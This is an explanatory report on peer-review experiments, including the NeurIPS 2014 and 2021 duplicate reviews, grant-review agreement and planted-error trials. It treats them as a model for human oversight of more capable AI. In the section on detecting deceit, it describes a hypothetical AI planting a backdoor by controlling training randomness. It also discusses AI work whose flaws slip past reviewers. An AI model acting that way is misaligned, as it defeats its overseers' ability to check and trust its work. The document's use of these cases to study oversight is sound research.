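# What experiments on scientific peer review reveal about verifying work beyond one's expertise

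## Peer review and the problem of overseeing more capable AI

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper or funding proposal before a journal publishes it or an agency funds it. Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues (2020), in *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review*, estimate that more than 65,000 English-language journals use it and that researchers spend 68.5 million hours a year on it. A reviewer normally works in the same field as the author but spends an afternoon on the paper, so the author, who has spent months or years on the particular problem, usually knows more about it.

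AI systems are beginning to outperform their supervisors at the work the supervisors are supposed to check, a problem similar to one that peer reviewers face. Researchers have run experiments on peer review for more than forty years. They have sent the same paper through review twice, planted errors in manuscripts, changed authors' names and submitted fabricated papers to unsuspecting journals. The results bear on how well people can verify work beyond their own expertise.

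### From submission to decision

At a journal, an editor first decides whether a manuscript deserves review (a refusal at this point is a "desk rejection") and then invites reviewers. *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations* (Barnett, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which two to four reviewers read the paper and send back comments and a recommendation. The editor considers these and decides whether to accept the paper, reject it or ask for revision. At 57% of the journals in Hamilton and colleagues' survey of 322 editors, reviewers know who wrote the paper but authors do not know who reviewed it; another 36% hide both identities. Only 6% of the editors said their journals encourage authors and reviewers to talk to each other.

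Computer science relies heavily on conferences, which run the same process to a fixed calendar. Several experiments in later sections took place at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its reviewing guidelines for 2026 gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June (NeurIPS, 2026). An area chair, a researcher who handles a batch of papers, then had until 22 July to write a provisional assessment listing the most important concerns. Authors answer in writing but may not revise the paper. The reviewers and the area chair discuss it, first with the authors and then without them. The area chair then settles on a recommendation with a more senior colleague, who takes difficult cases to the programme chairs. The organisers write in *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) that the area chairs' judgment in combining reviews "largely determines our program".

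Peer review takes weeks or months, but reviewers spend only a few hours of that time on the paper. Reviewers at the three journals that Barnett and colleagues surveyed spent a median of 3 hours on a review, and a median of 56 days passed between submission and review. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey-based estimate of what peer review costs, found a median of 4 hours for a first review and 2 hours for a second look at a revised paper. *The Peer Review Process* gives an average of 6 hours, with a total review time of 12 to 14 weeks in medicine and natural science and 25 weeks or more in economics and business. Reviewers also tend to use the time they are given. In a trial from the Peer Review Congress, extending the deadline to 21 days raised the median return time from 13 days to 19.

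The number of reviewers is growing more slowly than the number of submissions. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences, received 17,087 submissions in May 2026, up 62% from 10,518 in January, while the number of reviewers rose by 23% (*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026).

### What a reviewer sees

Reviewers see a paper's text, but the raw data, code and logs behind it usually stay with the author. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) limits the main text to nine pages, encourages authors to upload code without requiring it, and tells reviewers that they need not read the supplementary material. Its review form asks reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The description of level 3, "fairly confident", includes the sentence "Math/other details were not carefully checked." Only the description of level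 5 states that the reviewer checked them carefully.

Journals do not ask for much more. In Hamilton and colleagues' survey, 12% of journals required authors to post their data in a trusted repository, and 57% encouraged sharing without requiring it. These policies cover sharing after publication, so reviewers may see even less. Of the editors who took a clear position, 95% would support a reviewer's request for raw data, but about one in six of them would want a compelling reason first. Few editors outside the journals with mandatory sharing would make acceptance depend on the response to the request.

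Most of the reviewers interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* said that they do not request data or code unless the conference requires it. Even when code is available, reviewers may not run it. One engineer who answered the survey in *Reproducibility and replicability in research* (Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2025) reviews for conferences that encourage code submission but is unwilling to run the code, for lack of time. Another respondent tried to repeat a study from what the respondent called a good journal, obtained the raw data, and concluded that they were fake. These are single anecdotes, but in the second, the respondent found the evidence of fabrication in the raw data.

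Some other kinds of review examine more of the evidence than journal peer review does. A company seeking approval for a veterinary drug gives the regulator a full dossier, including the preliminary studies used to set the dose and the quality checks on the measurements. The journal article about the same drug is often limited to 4,000 to 5,000 words and, according to *Publication of registration studies for veterinary medicine in peer-reviewed academic journals*, generally omits those studies and checks.

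### Scalable oversight and the parallel with peer review

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, which concerns how to train a system well when human oversight is scarce. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, applied the term to systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Peer reviewers face both problems, since they have too little time and know less than the author about the work.

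This matters for AI because human judgments help to shape a model as well as filter its output. People rate what the model produces, a training process turns the ratings into a reward, and the model shifts towards whatever was rewarded. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If the judges are wrong in some consistent way, the training rewards the mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the errors left in research done by AI systems will therefore tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss.

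When peer review is used as a model of AI oversight, the author stands for the more capable AI, the reviewer for the human overseer, and acceptance for the reward. An author whose career depends on acceptance has a reason to write papers that reviewers will accept, and those papers may have flaws that reviewers can't detect. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, drew an optimistic conclusion from the comparison in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike estimated that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Leike concluded that evaluating research is much easier than producing it. Whether agreement between committees supports that conclusion is disputed, as is how far the comparison holds, and a later section covers the arguments.

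Some developers of AI research systems have modeled automated review on human peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that assesses only the finished paper and none of the intermediate stages, because human reviewers typically work that way.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human reviewers well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. One such protocol is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. Researchers test these protocols partly through sandwiching experiments, in which non-specialists supervise a model on a task and researchers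 score the results against specialists' answers.

### Three tasks in one review

Review involves at least three different jobs: finding errors, judging importance and detecting deceit. The NeurIPS form partly separates them, with separate scores for technical quality, clarity, significance and originality, but it has no score for honesty, and reviewers also give a single overall score.

Of a reviewer's jobs, finding errors is the one with a clear right answer. Someone with enough time and the necessary records can determine whether a proof contains an invalid step or whether a reported average follows from the reported numbers, and other people can check their conclusion.

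Importance is different because it depends on whether other researchers later use the work and whether the finding holds in new settings, which a reviewer has to predict. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but they did correlate among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence also attributed half of the variation in scores to subjective differences between reviewers. Citations are a poor measure of importance because they partly reflect fashion and fame, but nobody has a much better one.

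An author who deceives knows it, but the paper may contain no trace of the deceit. A competent fabricator makes the numbers consistent and the methods sensible, so a reviewer who searches for errors finds nothing. Even when a number is wrong, the reviewer has to guess whether it was a mistake or a lie. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* concedes that deliberately deceptive AI work may be far harder to evaluate than honest work. Its example is training code in which a malicious system plants a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour) purely by controlling the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who does not know this is possible will approve the code.

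Even for errors, the right answer is mostly unavailable at the time of review. Boudreau points out in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that reviewers do not repeat the experiment or reanalyse the data. They judge whether the work looks plausible, rigorous and coherent, using existing knowledge to assess something meant to go beyond it. Later replication and criticism often settle whether a result was correct, sometimes after years. Reviewers seem aware of how little they can be sure of. When Barnett and colleagues asked them to divide 100% among the recommendations they might have given, only 23% of reviewers put all of it on one.

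This limits what anyone can learn from ordinary reviews, because there is no answer key to score them against. It also means that only part of peer review resembles the oversight problem as AI researchers usually pose it. AISI assumes that a model's output has a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if the judge cannot see it yet. Finding errors fits that assumption well, but judging importance fits it much less well.

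### Measures

The detection rate is the share of known flaws that an evaluator reports. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system had a detection rate of 71%.

A false positive is a reported flaw that is not a flaw, or sound work that an evaluator rejects. If a reviewer lists ten flaws and three are imaginary, those three are false positives. A journal that rejects 20 of 100 sound papers has a false positive rate of 20%. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a reviewer who objects to every sentence will catch every flaw. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the 71% detection rate could come from a precise system or from one that also flags many things that are not flaws.

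Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, is agreement between evaluators beyond what luck would give. With *p* for the observed share of agreement and *c* for the share that chance would produce,

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose that two committees each accept a quarter of all papers. Deciding at random, they would both accept 6.25% and both reject 56.25%, and so agree on 62.5%. The 77% agreement that Leike cites would then give a kappa of (0.77 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.39, which sounds a good deal less impressive.

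Kappa measures consistency between evaluators, who can be consistently wrong if they share the same mistakes. These correlated errors also reduce the value of adding more evaluators. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors in a paper will together catch 75% of them if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same ones.

### What each kind of study can measure

No single design covers all three tasks. Repeating a review requires no answer key, but it measures only whether reviewers agree, not who was right. Planting an error creates an answer key but makes the manuscript artificial, so Boudreau, whose synthesis covers 52 published experiments, advises caution in interpreting such results.

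| Design | What researchers do | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat reviews | Have separate reviewers judge the same submission | Agreement | Which reviewers were right |
| Planted errors | Insert known flaws into a manuscript | Detection rate | Performance on natural errors; often false positives |
| Specialists against non-specialists | Give the same work to people with different expertise | How far expertise changes the verdict | Who is right, where no answer key exists |
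| Changed signals | Alter or hide cues such as the author's name | The pull of cues other than the content | The true quality of the work |
| Fraud tests and audits | Submit a fabricated or disguised paper without the journal's knowledge (a sting study), or examine the records behind published papers | How often bad work passes; what only the records reveal | For sting studies, how common fraud is |
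| Strategic behaviour | Observe reviewers and authors who can gain from a particular outcome | How incentives shift scores and effort | Manipulation that nobody notices |
| Trials of aids | Assign training, checklists, discussion or AI help to some reviewers | Whether the aid changes reviews | Whether better reviews lead to better decisions |
| AI as reviewer | Give AI systems planted errors, or compare their reviews with expert ratings | Detection rate; agreement with experts | Errors that the experts also miss |
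| People judging AI | Have people assess a model's answers to questions with known solutions | Accuracy, with and without help | Performance where nobody knows the solution |

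## Repeat reviews of the same submission

Sending the same work to two independent groups of reviewers shows how much a decision depends on who makes it. This doubles the labour, so few organisers have tried it on a large scale. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) identifies only two experiments that directly measure how often a conference's decisions would change with new reviewers. Both took place at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021.

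### The 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs in 2014, picked 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions for double review. They split the reviewers into two committees at random and divided the area chairs by hand, so that each side had experts in every subject. Each committee read its own reply from the authors and reached its own decision. Four papers dropped out along the way. Cortes and Lawrence report these decisions on the other 166:

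| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Lawrence had guessed 20% and Cortes 25%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%. People reacted more strongly to the share of each committee's accepted papers that the other rejected. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted, and committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that committee 2 accepted. About half of the conference's papers would have been different if the other committee had chosen them.

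For kappa, the observed agreement is 123/166, or 0.741. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and committee 2 accepted 26.5%, so chance alone would produce agreement of

0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 0.613,

and kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33. The committees got a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The committees agreed more often on rejections than on acceptances, mostly because the acceptance rate was low. Each committee would have accepted only about 17.5% of the papers that the other rejected, but a committee that accepted a quarter of the papers at random would also have rejected about three-quarters of those papers. Relative to chance, the committees agreed about equally well on acceptances and rejections.

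Each committee accepted only about 40 papers, so the estimate of their agreement is imprecise. Lawrence's talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* gives a plausible range of 38% to 64% for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept, compared with 25% if it chose at random. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, also knew which papers were duplicates and may have treated them a little more kindly.

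### The 2021 repetition

By 2021 NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that its decisions had become more random. That year's programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they duplicated a random 10% of submissions, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split them at random between the two copies. This time nobody on the committees knew about the duplication, and the submitting authors learned of it just before they received their reviews.

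Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review at that point, both committees accepted 99, only one committee accepted 203, and both rejected 462. Authors withdrew the remaining 118. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Leike's 77% agreement figure comes from this result. Using the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%, kappa is about 0.35, slightly below the 0.39 calculated earlier with an assumed rate of 25%. Again, about half of the acceptances (50.6%) would not have survived a second review.

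The 23% figure counts all 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, which is partly fair because authors were most likely to withdraw when both committees seemed set to reject. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%, and kappa falls to about 0.31. Either way, the result is close to that of 2014, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that growth had made decisions noisier.

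Uneven effort by authors may have distorted the comparison. The chairs asked them to answer both sets of reviews independently, but some put more effort into the copy that had the better chance. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher average score. NeurIPS eventually accepted just two of these papers, so ignoring one copy's reviews explains very few of the 203 split decisions. Less visible differences in effort could explain more. Committees accepted 22.7% of duplicated papers and 25.8% of the rest, a gap too large for sampling error alone to explain, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that uneven effort contributed to it.

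No later conference appears to have rerun its whole process. Huang instead used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate what a second committee would have done. Huang estimated 20 to 25% disagreement between committees from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. These estimates may be low, because the same method predicted 21.9% disagreement for NeurIPS 2021, where the experiment had found 26.6%.

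### Selectivity and arbitrary decisions

In 2021, area chairs marked some recommendations as open to change, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could calculate what would have happened if the conference had accepted fewer or more papers. NeurIPS also selects a few accepted papers for talks ("orals") or extra attention ("spotlights"), and counting only these as accepted approximates a very strict conference.

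| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of acceptances the other committee rejects | Same share under random choice | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
| Actual acceptances, minus those open to rejection | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| Actual acceptances, plus rejections open to acceptance | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

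A stricter conference would therefore make more arbitrary choices, and a more generous one would improve on random selection about as much as the real one. Lawrence's explanation is that there is no gap in quality between good and bad papers, and the cut-off often falls where the most papers are of similar quality. A strict conference also has many more papers that it should reject, so it has more chances to accept one by mistake.

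The top row, for orals and spotlights, is weaker evidence than the others. Senior area chairs and programme chairs choose these papers partly for their appeal to a broad audience, so the row reflects a different criterion as well as a higher standard. The second row does not have this problem and still shows a clear drop, from 35% to 25%.

### Grant proposals

In the best-known repeat review of grant proposals, *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new experts rate 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them. According to Boudreau, the average ratings from the two rounds correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field, and the new ratings would have reversed the funding decision on 25 to 30% of the proposals.

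Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the merits of the proposal and its author, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". In a sample with equal numbers of funded and unfunded proposals, coin tosses would reverse half of the decisions, so a reversal rate of 25% is midway between chance and perfect agreement. Reversal rates of 25 to 30% correspond to a kappa of 0.4 to 0.5, which is somewhat better agreement than at NeurIPS.

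In *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1985) called the word "reversal" misleading. The NSF funded only 36 to 41% of new proposals in these fields in 1975, so the sample did not resemble the pool that its officers chose from. The officers also read the reviewers' comments, whereas Cole and colleagues counted a reversal whenever a proposal fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Harnad is right that nobody reversed an actual funding decision, but his objection concerns how to describe the disagreement. The correlations still leave 56 to 64% of the variation in one set of ratings unexplained by the other.

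It is less clear how closely individual experts agreed, because those correlations depend on how many reviews were averaged, and the sources give different counts. Boudreau reports roughly a dozen new reviews per proposal, while Harnad infers from the published tables that there were fewer than four. If there were a dozen, individual reviewers must have disagreed much more than the averages did, since averaging cancels much of the disagreement. The new reviewers also knew that no money depended on their ratings.

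### Agreement between individual reviewers

Most studies of agreement compare the reviewers of a single submission with each other, which needs no second committee. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 such studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17. (Peters and Ceci's well-known resubmission of published psychology papers is a different kind of test, because they also changed the authors' names, and a later section covers it.)

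Many of these studies use another statistic, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between submissions. The rest comes from reviewers giving different scores to the same submission. Bornmann and colleagues found a mean of 0.34, or 0.23 when they gave large studies more weight. The lower figure is probably more accurate. Larger studies reported less agreement, which would happen if small studies were more likely to be published when they found high agreement.

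Grant reviewers do no better. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found intraclass correlations for a single review of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The Norwegian Cancer Society, where *r* was 0.29, would need eight reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The Foundation Dam, where *r* was 0.18, would need 14. The four funders used between three and five on average. The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are not correlated.

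These coefficients depend on the submissions in the pool as well as on the reviewers. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam had the lowest intraclass correlation of the four funders, but their scores were also the closest together in absolute terms, differing from the average for the same application by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The correlation was low because the applications varied little in their average scores. The same problem affects a frequently cited experiment described by Boudreau, in which Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 experienced reviewers to score 25 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and found an intraclass correlation of zero. All 25 projects had eventually won funding, nine of them after a revision, so the reviewers were comparing strong proposals with one another. They could not do this reliably, but they might still have been able to tell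 strong proposals from weak ones.

Changing who reviews does not necessarily change how much reviewers disagree. Applicants for time on the ALMA radio telescope in Chile now rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. According to *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), the ranks a proposal received typically had a spread of 2.63 places, compared with 2.59 in a simulation based on earlier expert panels' scores before discussion.

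### Causes of disagreement

Two competent reviewers can disagree because one of them was in a generous mood, because one knows something that the other does not, or because they want different things from a paper. Repeat reviews register all of these as the same thing. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate that half of the variation in scores is subjective shows why. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as

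*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *f* is the quality on which all reviewers agree, *b* is the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and *ε* is whatever remains. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, the shared part and the remainder are about equal. Cortes and Lawrence describe the remainder as subjective opinion. But a reviewer who misunderstood a proof would add to it, as would one who was alone in noticing that the proof was wrong, or one who finds the topic dull.

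Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences in leniency between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual harshness would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%, and a funder would gain very little by replacing its harshest reviewers.

After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 split decisions. In 48% of the responses, the respondents considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement, which one area chair called "noise on the decision frontier". In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other had been right. The people who replied may have been more diligent than those who didn't, and people are often reluctant to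 admit that they got a decision wrong. Still, the committees' recommendations also suggest that some of the splits were borderline. If borderline verdicts that could have been changed to match the other committee's are counted as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%.

In some of the remaining cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. An organiser who averages the scores or takes a vote may lose this information, so it makes more sense to check whether the flaw is real. NeurIPS did roughly this in the experiment. It accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers on those grounds. For two more, the committees could not agree on whether the flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both.

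Reviewers agreed even less on ethics flags than on verdicts. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would produce an overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Still, when one committee raised a concern, the other usually either didn't think of it or didn't consider it worth raising.

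Some disagreement would probably persist even if all reviewers knew as much as the authors. In a survey summarised in Communications of the ACM, authors who had submitted several papers to NeurIPS in 2021 ranked them by scientific contribution. When two co-authors had both ranked the same pair of papers, they disagreed about a third of the time. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another rejected, the author also disagreed with the reviewers about a third of the time, ranking the rejected paper higher. Random rankings would disagree half the time.

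Co-authors know their own paper far better than any reviewer does and can usually see the data behind it, so ignorance of the details is unlikely to explain all of their disagreement. The survey does not prove that the papers' merits were unclear, however, because each co-author may favour the paper on which they did more of the work. Authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance, with a median prediction of 70% against an actual rate of about 26%.

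Stephen Cole, who co-wrote the NSF study, came to a similar view about science in general. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, he attributes low agreement to the lack of consensus at the research frontier of every discipline, not to biased reviewers or the review system. Harnad goes further and considers some disagreement essential to science. Both arguments apply better to the importance of a result than to its correctness.

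### Consistency and accuracy

Repeat reviews can put a lower limit on error if every paper has one correct decision. Whenever two committees disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the 25.9% disagreement in 2014 means that the committees were wrong about at least 13% of the papers on average. The upper limit is 87%, because they could also have been wrong about every paper on which they agreed. If some papers have no single correct decision, as is likely when reviewers judge importance, even the lower limit does not hold.

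Agreement between committees is poor evidence that their decisions are accurate. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain, and so agree perfectly but make poor choices. They also argue that inconsistent mistakes are preferable to consistent ones, since a mistake that every committee shares would keep out the same kind of good paper every time. A paper rejected through bad luck can still go elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS did not accept in 2014 to other venues, many of them highly regarded.

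Reviewers can also come to agree without learning more about the paper. ICLR reviewers see each other's scores before settling on their own, and some move towards the group. Huang's model attributes this convergence to the paper's quality, which may be one reason it predicted too little disagreement. Adding some randomness to the final decision also closes most of the gap, so convergence may not be the full explanation. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts on 24 papers. An author who saw only one set of those reviews would have had no sign of the disagreement. According to *APRES* (2026), committees of language models agree with each other more than human committees do, but this doesn't show whether they are right.

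Testing reviewers' accuracy requires an outside measure, and Cortes and Lawrence used citation counts. Reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.05 with the logarithm of citations among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could find online. Reviewers had also judged separately whether each paper might have a major impact, and that judgment had a correlation of 0.16 with citations among accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both make reviewers more confident and attract more citations.

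Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Boudreau similarly concludes from experiments across many fields that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. The citation data support this only weakly, because accepted papers had already passed a cut-off based largely on their scores, and a correlation is harder to detect when the scores cover a narrow range. Even among rejected papers, scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in citations, and that calculation leaves out the 584 papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace. The conference also rejected some influential work, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

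## Errors planted in manuscripts

Editors at two medical journals tested reviewers' accuracy by planting errors in manuscripts. In three experiments, reviewers on average reported between a quarter and a third of the main errors.

| | Baxt and colleagues | Godlee, Gale and Martyn | Schroter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Annals of Emergency Medicine | BMJ | BMJ |
| Manuscript | An invented clinical trial | An accepted paper, altered | Three published trials, altered |
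| Planted errors | 10 major, 13 minor | 8 | 9 major and 5 minor in each paper |
| Reviewers | 203 | 221 | 607 |
| Average found | About a third of the major errors, a quarter of the minor ones | About 2 of 8 (25%) | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the 9 major errors (29%, 30% and 33%) |

### Three experiments at medical journals

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, three of them editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, tested that journal's reviewers. According to Boudreau, they invented a trial in which an intravenous drug, propranolol, relieved acute migraine, and wrote it up so that it looked sound at first glance. The fictional researchers flipped a coin at midnight to decide which treatment patients would get the next day, so anyone who knew the result could choose which patients to enrol. The paper also gave no criteria for who could enter the trial, used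 an unvalidated pain scale, and drew conclusions that its results did not support. Smaller faults included misspelled drug names and outdated references.

Two months earlier, the journal had told its reviewers that it would soon assess their performance, without saying how, and had let them opt out. It sent the manuscript to 262 people and got 203 reviews back. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A reader with no special knowledge of migraine could spot that by comparing two parts of the paper.

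For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a real paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had accepted but not yet printed. They inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation and sent it to 420 reviewers. They mainly wanted to find out whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to the number of errors found, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 in every group. In *Peer review* (2011), Martyn described the spread through an imaginary conversation between an editor and Socrates. A few reviewers reported four or five of the errors, more reported one or two, and "quite a lot" reported none. Some reviewers also wrote angry letters when they learned of the test.

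The largest of the three experiments, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), was a trial of reviewer training, also at the BMJ. The team recruited about half of the 1,256 reviewers they considered and sent each recruit three papers during the study. The papers described real randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work. The team removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added the errors. Two researchers then counted the planted errors reported in each review without knowing who had written it. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, so careless scoring does not explain the low totals.

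The first paper gives the best estimate of what ordinary reviewers find, because everyone reviewed it before any training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) shows that they reported an average of 2.58 of its nine major errors. The averages for the second and third papers include reviewers who had received training, which helped a little. Untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 major errors in the second paper.

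Reviewers also varied widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been more skilled or tried harder than others.

### Rejection and the errors found

Reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers. In a randomised trial, chance should decide who gets which treatment, and the trial loses most of its value if someone can influence the allocation. Reviewers of medical trials know to look for this, but many missed it. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer errors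 overall. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to rely on reviewers to catch most major errors, especially those that concern the context of a study.

The obvious explanation for the gap is that reviewers who find serious errors recommend rejection. Careful reviewers may be stricter as well as better at finding errors. A reviewer who dislikes a paper may also search harder for reasons to reject it. Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work, and reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect, according to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010).

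Many reviewers recommended rejection despite missing most of the errors. Schroter and colleagues considered their papers poor enough that rejection was the right answer, and about three-quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended it for the second and third papers. Only 15 of Baxt and colleagues' 203 reviewers recommended accepting the migraine paper, which Boudreau offers as another way to read the data. In a random panel of three of those reviewers, a majority would favour acceptance only about 1.5% of the time, and an editor would probably catch some of those cases.

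That is much less reassuring for papers with one error than for papers with 23. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each major error, and finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another, the reviewer will miss all the errors in a paper with nine only about 5% of the time. If the paper has a single major error, the reviewer will miss it 71% of the time. Reviewers who reliably reject terrible papers may therefore still approve a paper that looks good but has one fatal flaw.

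### Early stopping and other objections

Experimenters can count only the errors that reviewers write down. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described reviewing the BMJ paper with eight errors without knowing that it was part of an experiment. Greenhalgh listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted fuller comments. They never asked for them. Greenhalgh suspects that many other busy reviewers also stopped after listing fatal flaws and went back to their day jobs.

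Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn the paper. If so, the counts understate what reviewers noticed, and even more what they could have found if asked for a complete list. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor who only needs to know whether to reject the paper.

Early stopping can't explain most of the missed errors, though. Reviewers who had decided to reject the paper had the best reason to stop, yet they reported more errors than the others. Reviewers who thought the paper could be saved should have listed everything that needed fixing, but they reported fewer errors. Early stopping also doesn't explain why some reviewers reported no errors. Greenhalgh's three flaws, if all were planted, already exceeded the average for that experiment.

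The artificial setting may have affected the results in either direction. Schroter and colleagues did not pay the reviewers and told them that the papers were part of a study. Some may have tried less hard because nothing depended on the review, and others harder because someone would grade it. A few searched the literature and found the original articles. Some of them assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. In the earlier BMJ experiment, one group did not know it was in a study and found about as many errors as the others, but the groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

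The reviewers who took part were probably better than average. In the training trial, those who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 of its major errors on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, and 58% of them had recommended rejection, compared with 70%. Reviewers who never agreed to take part may have been weaker still.

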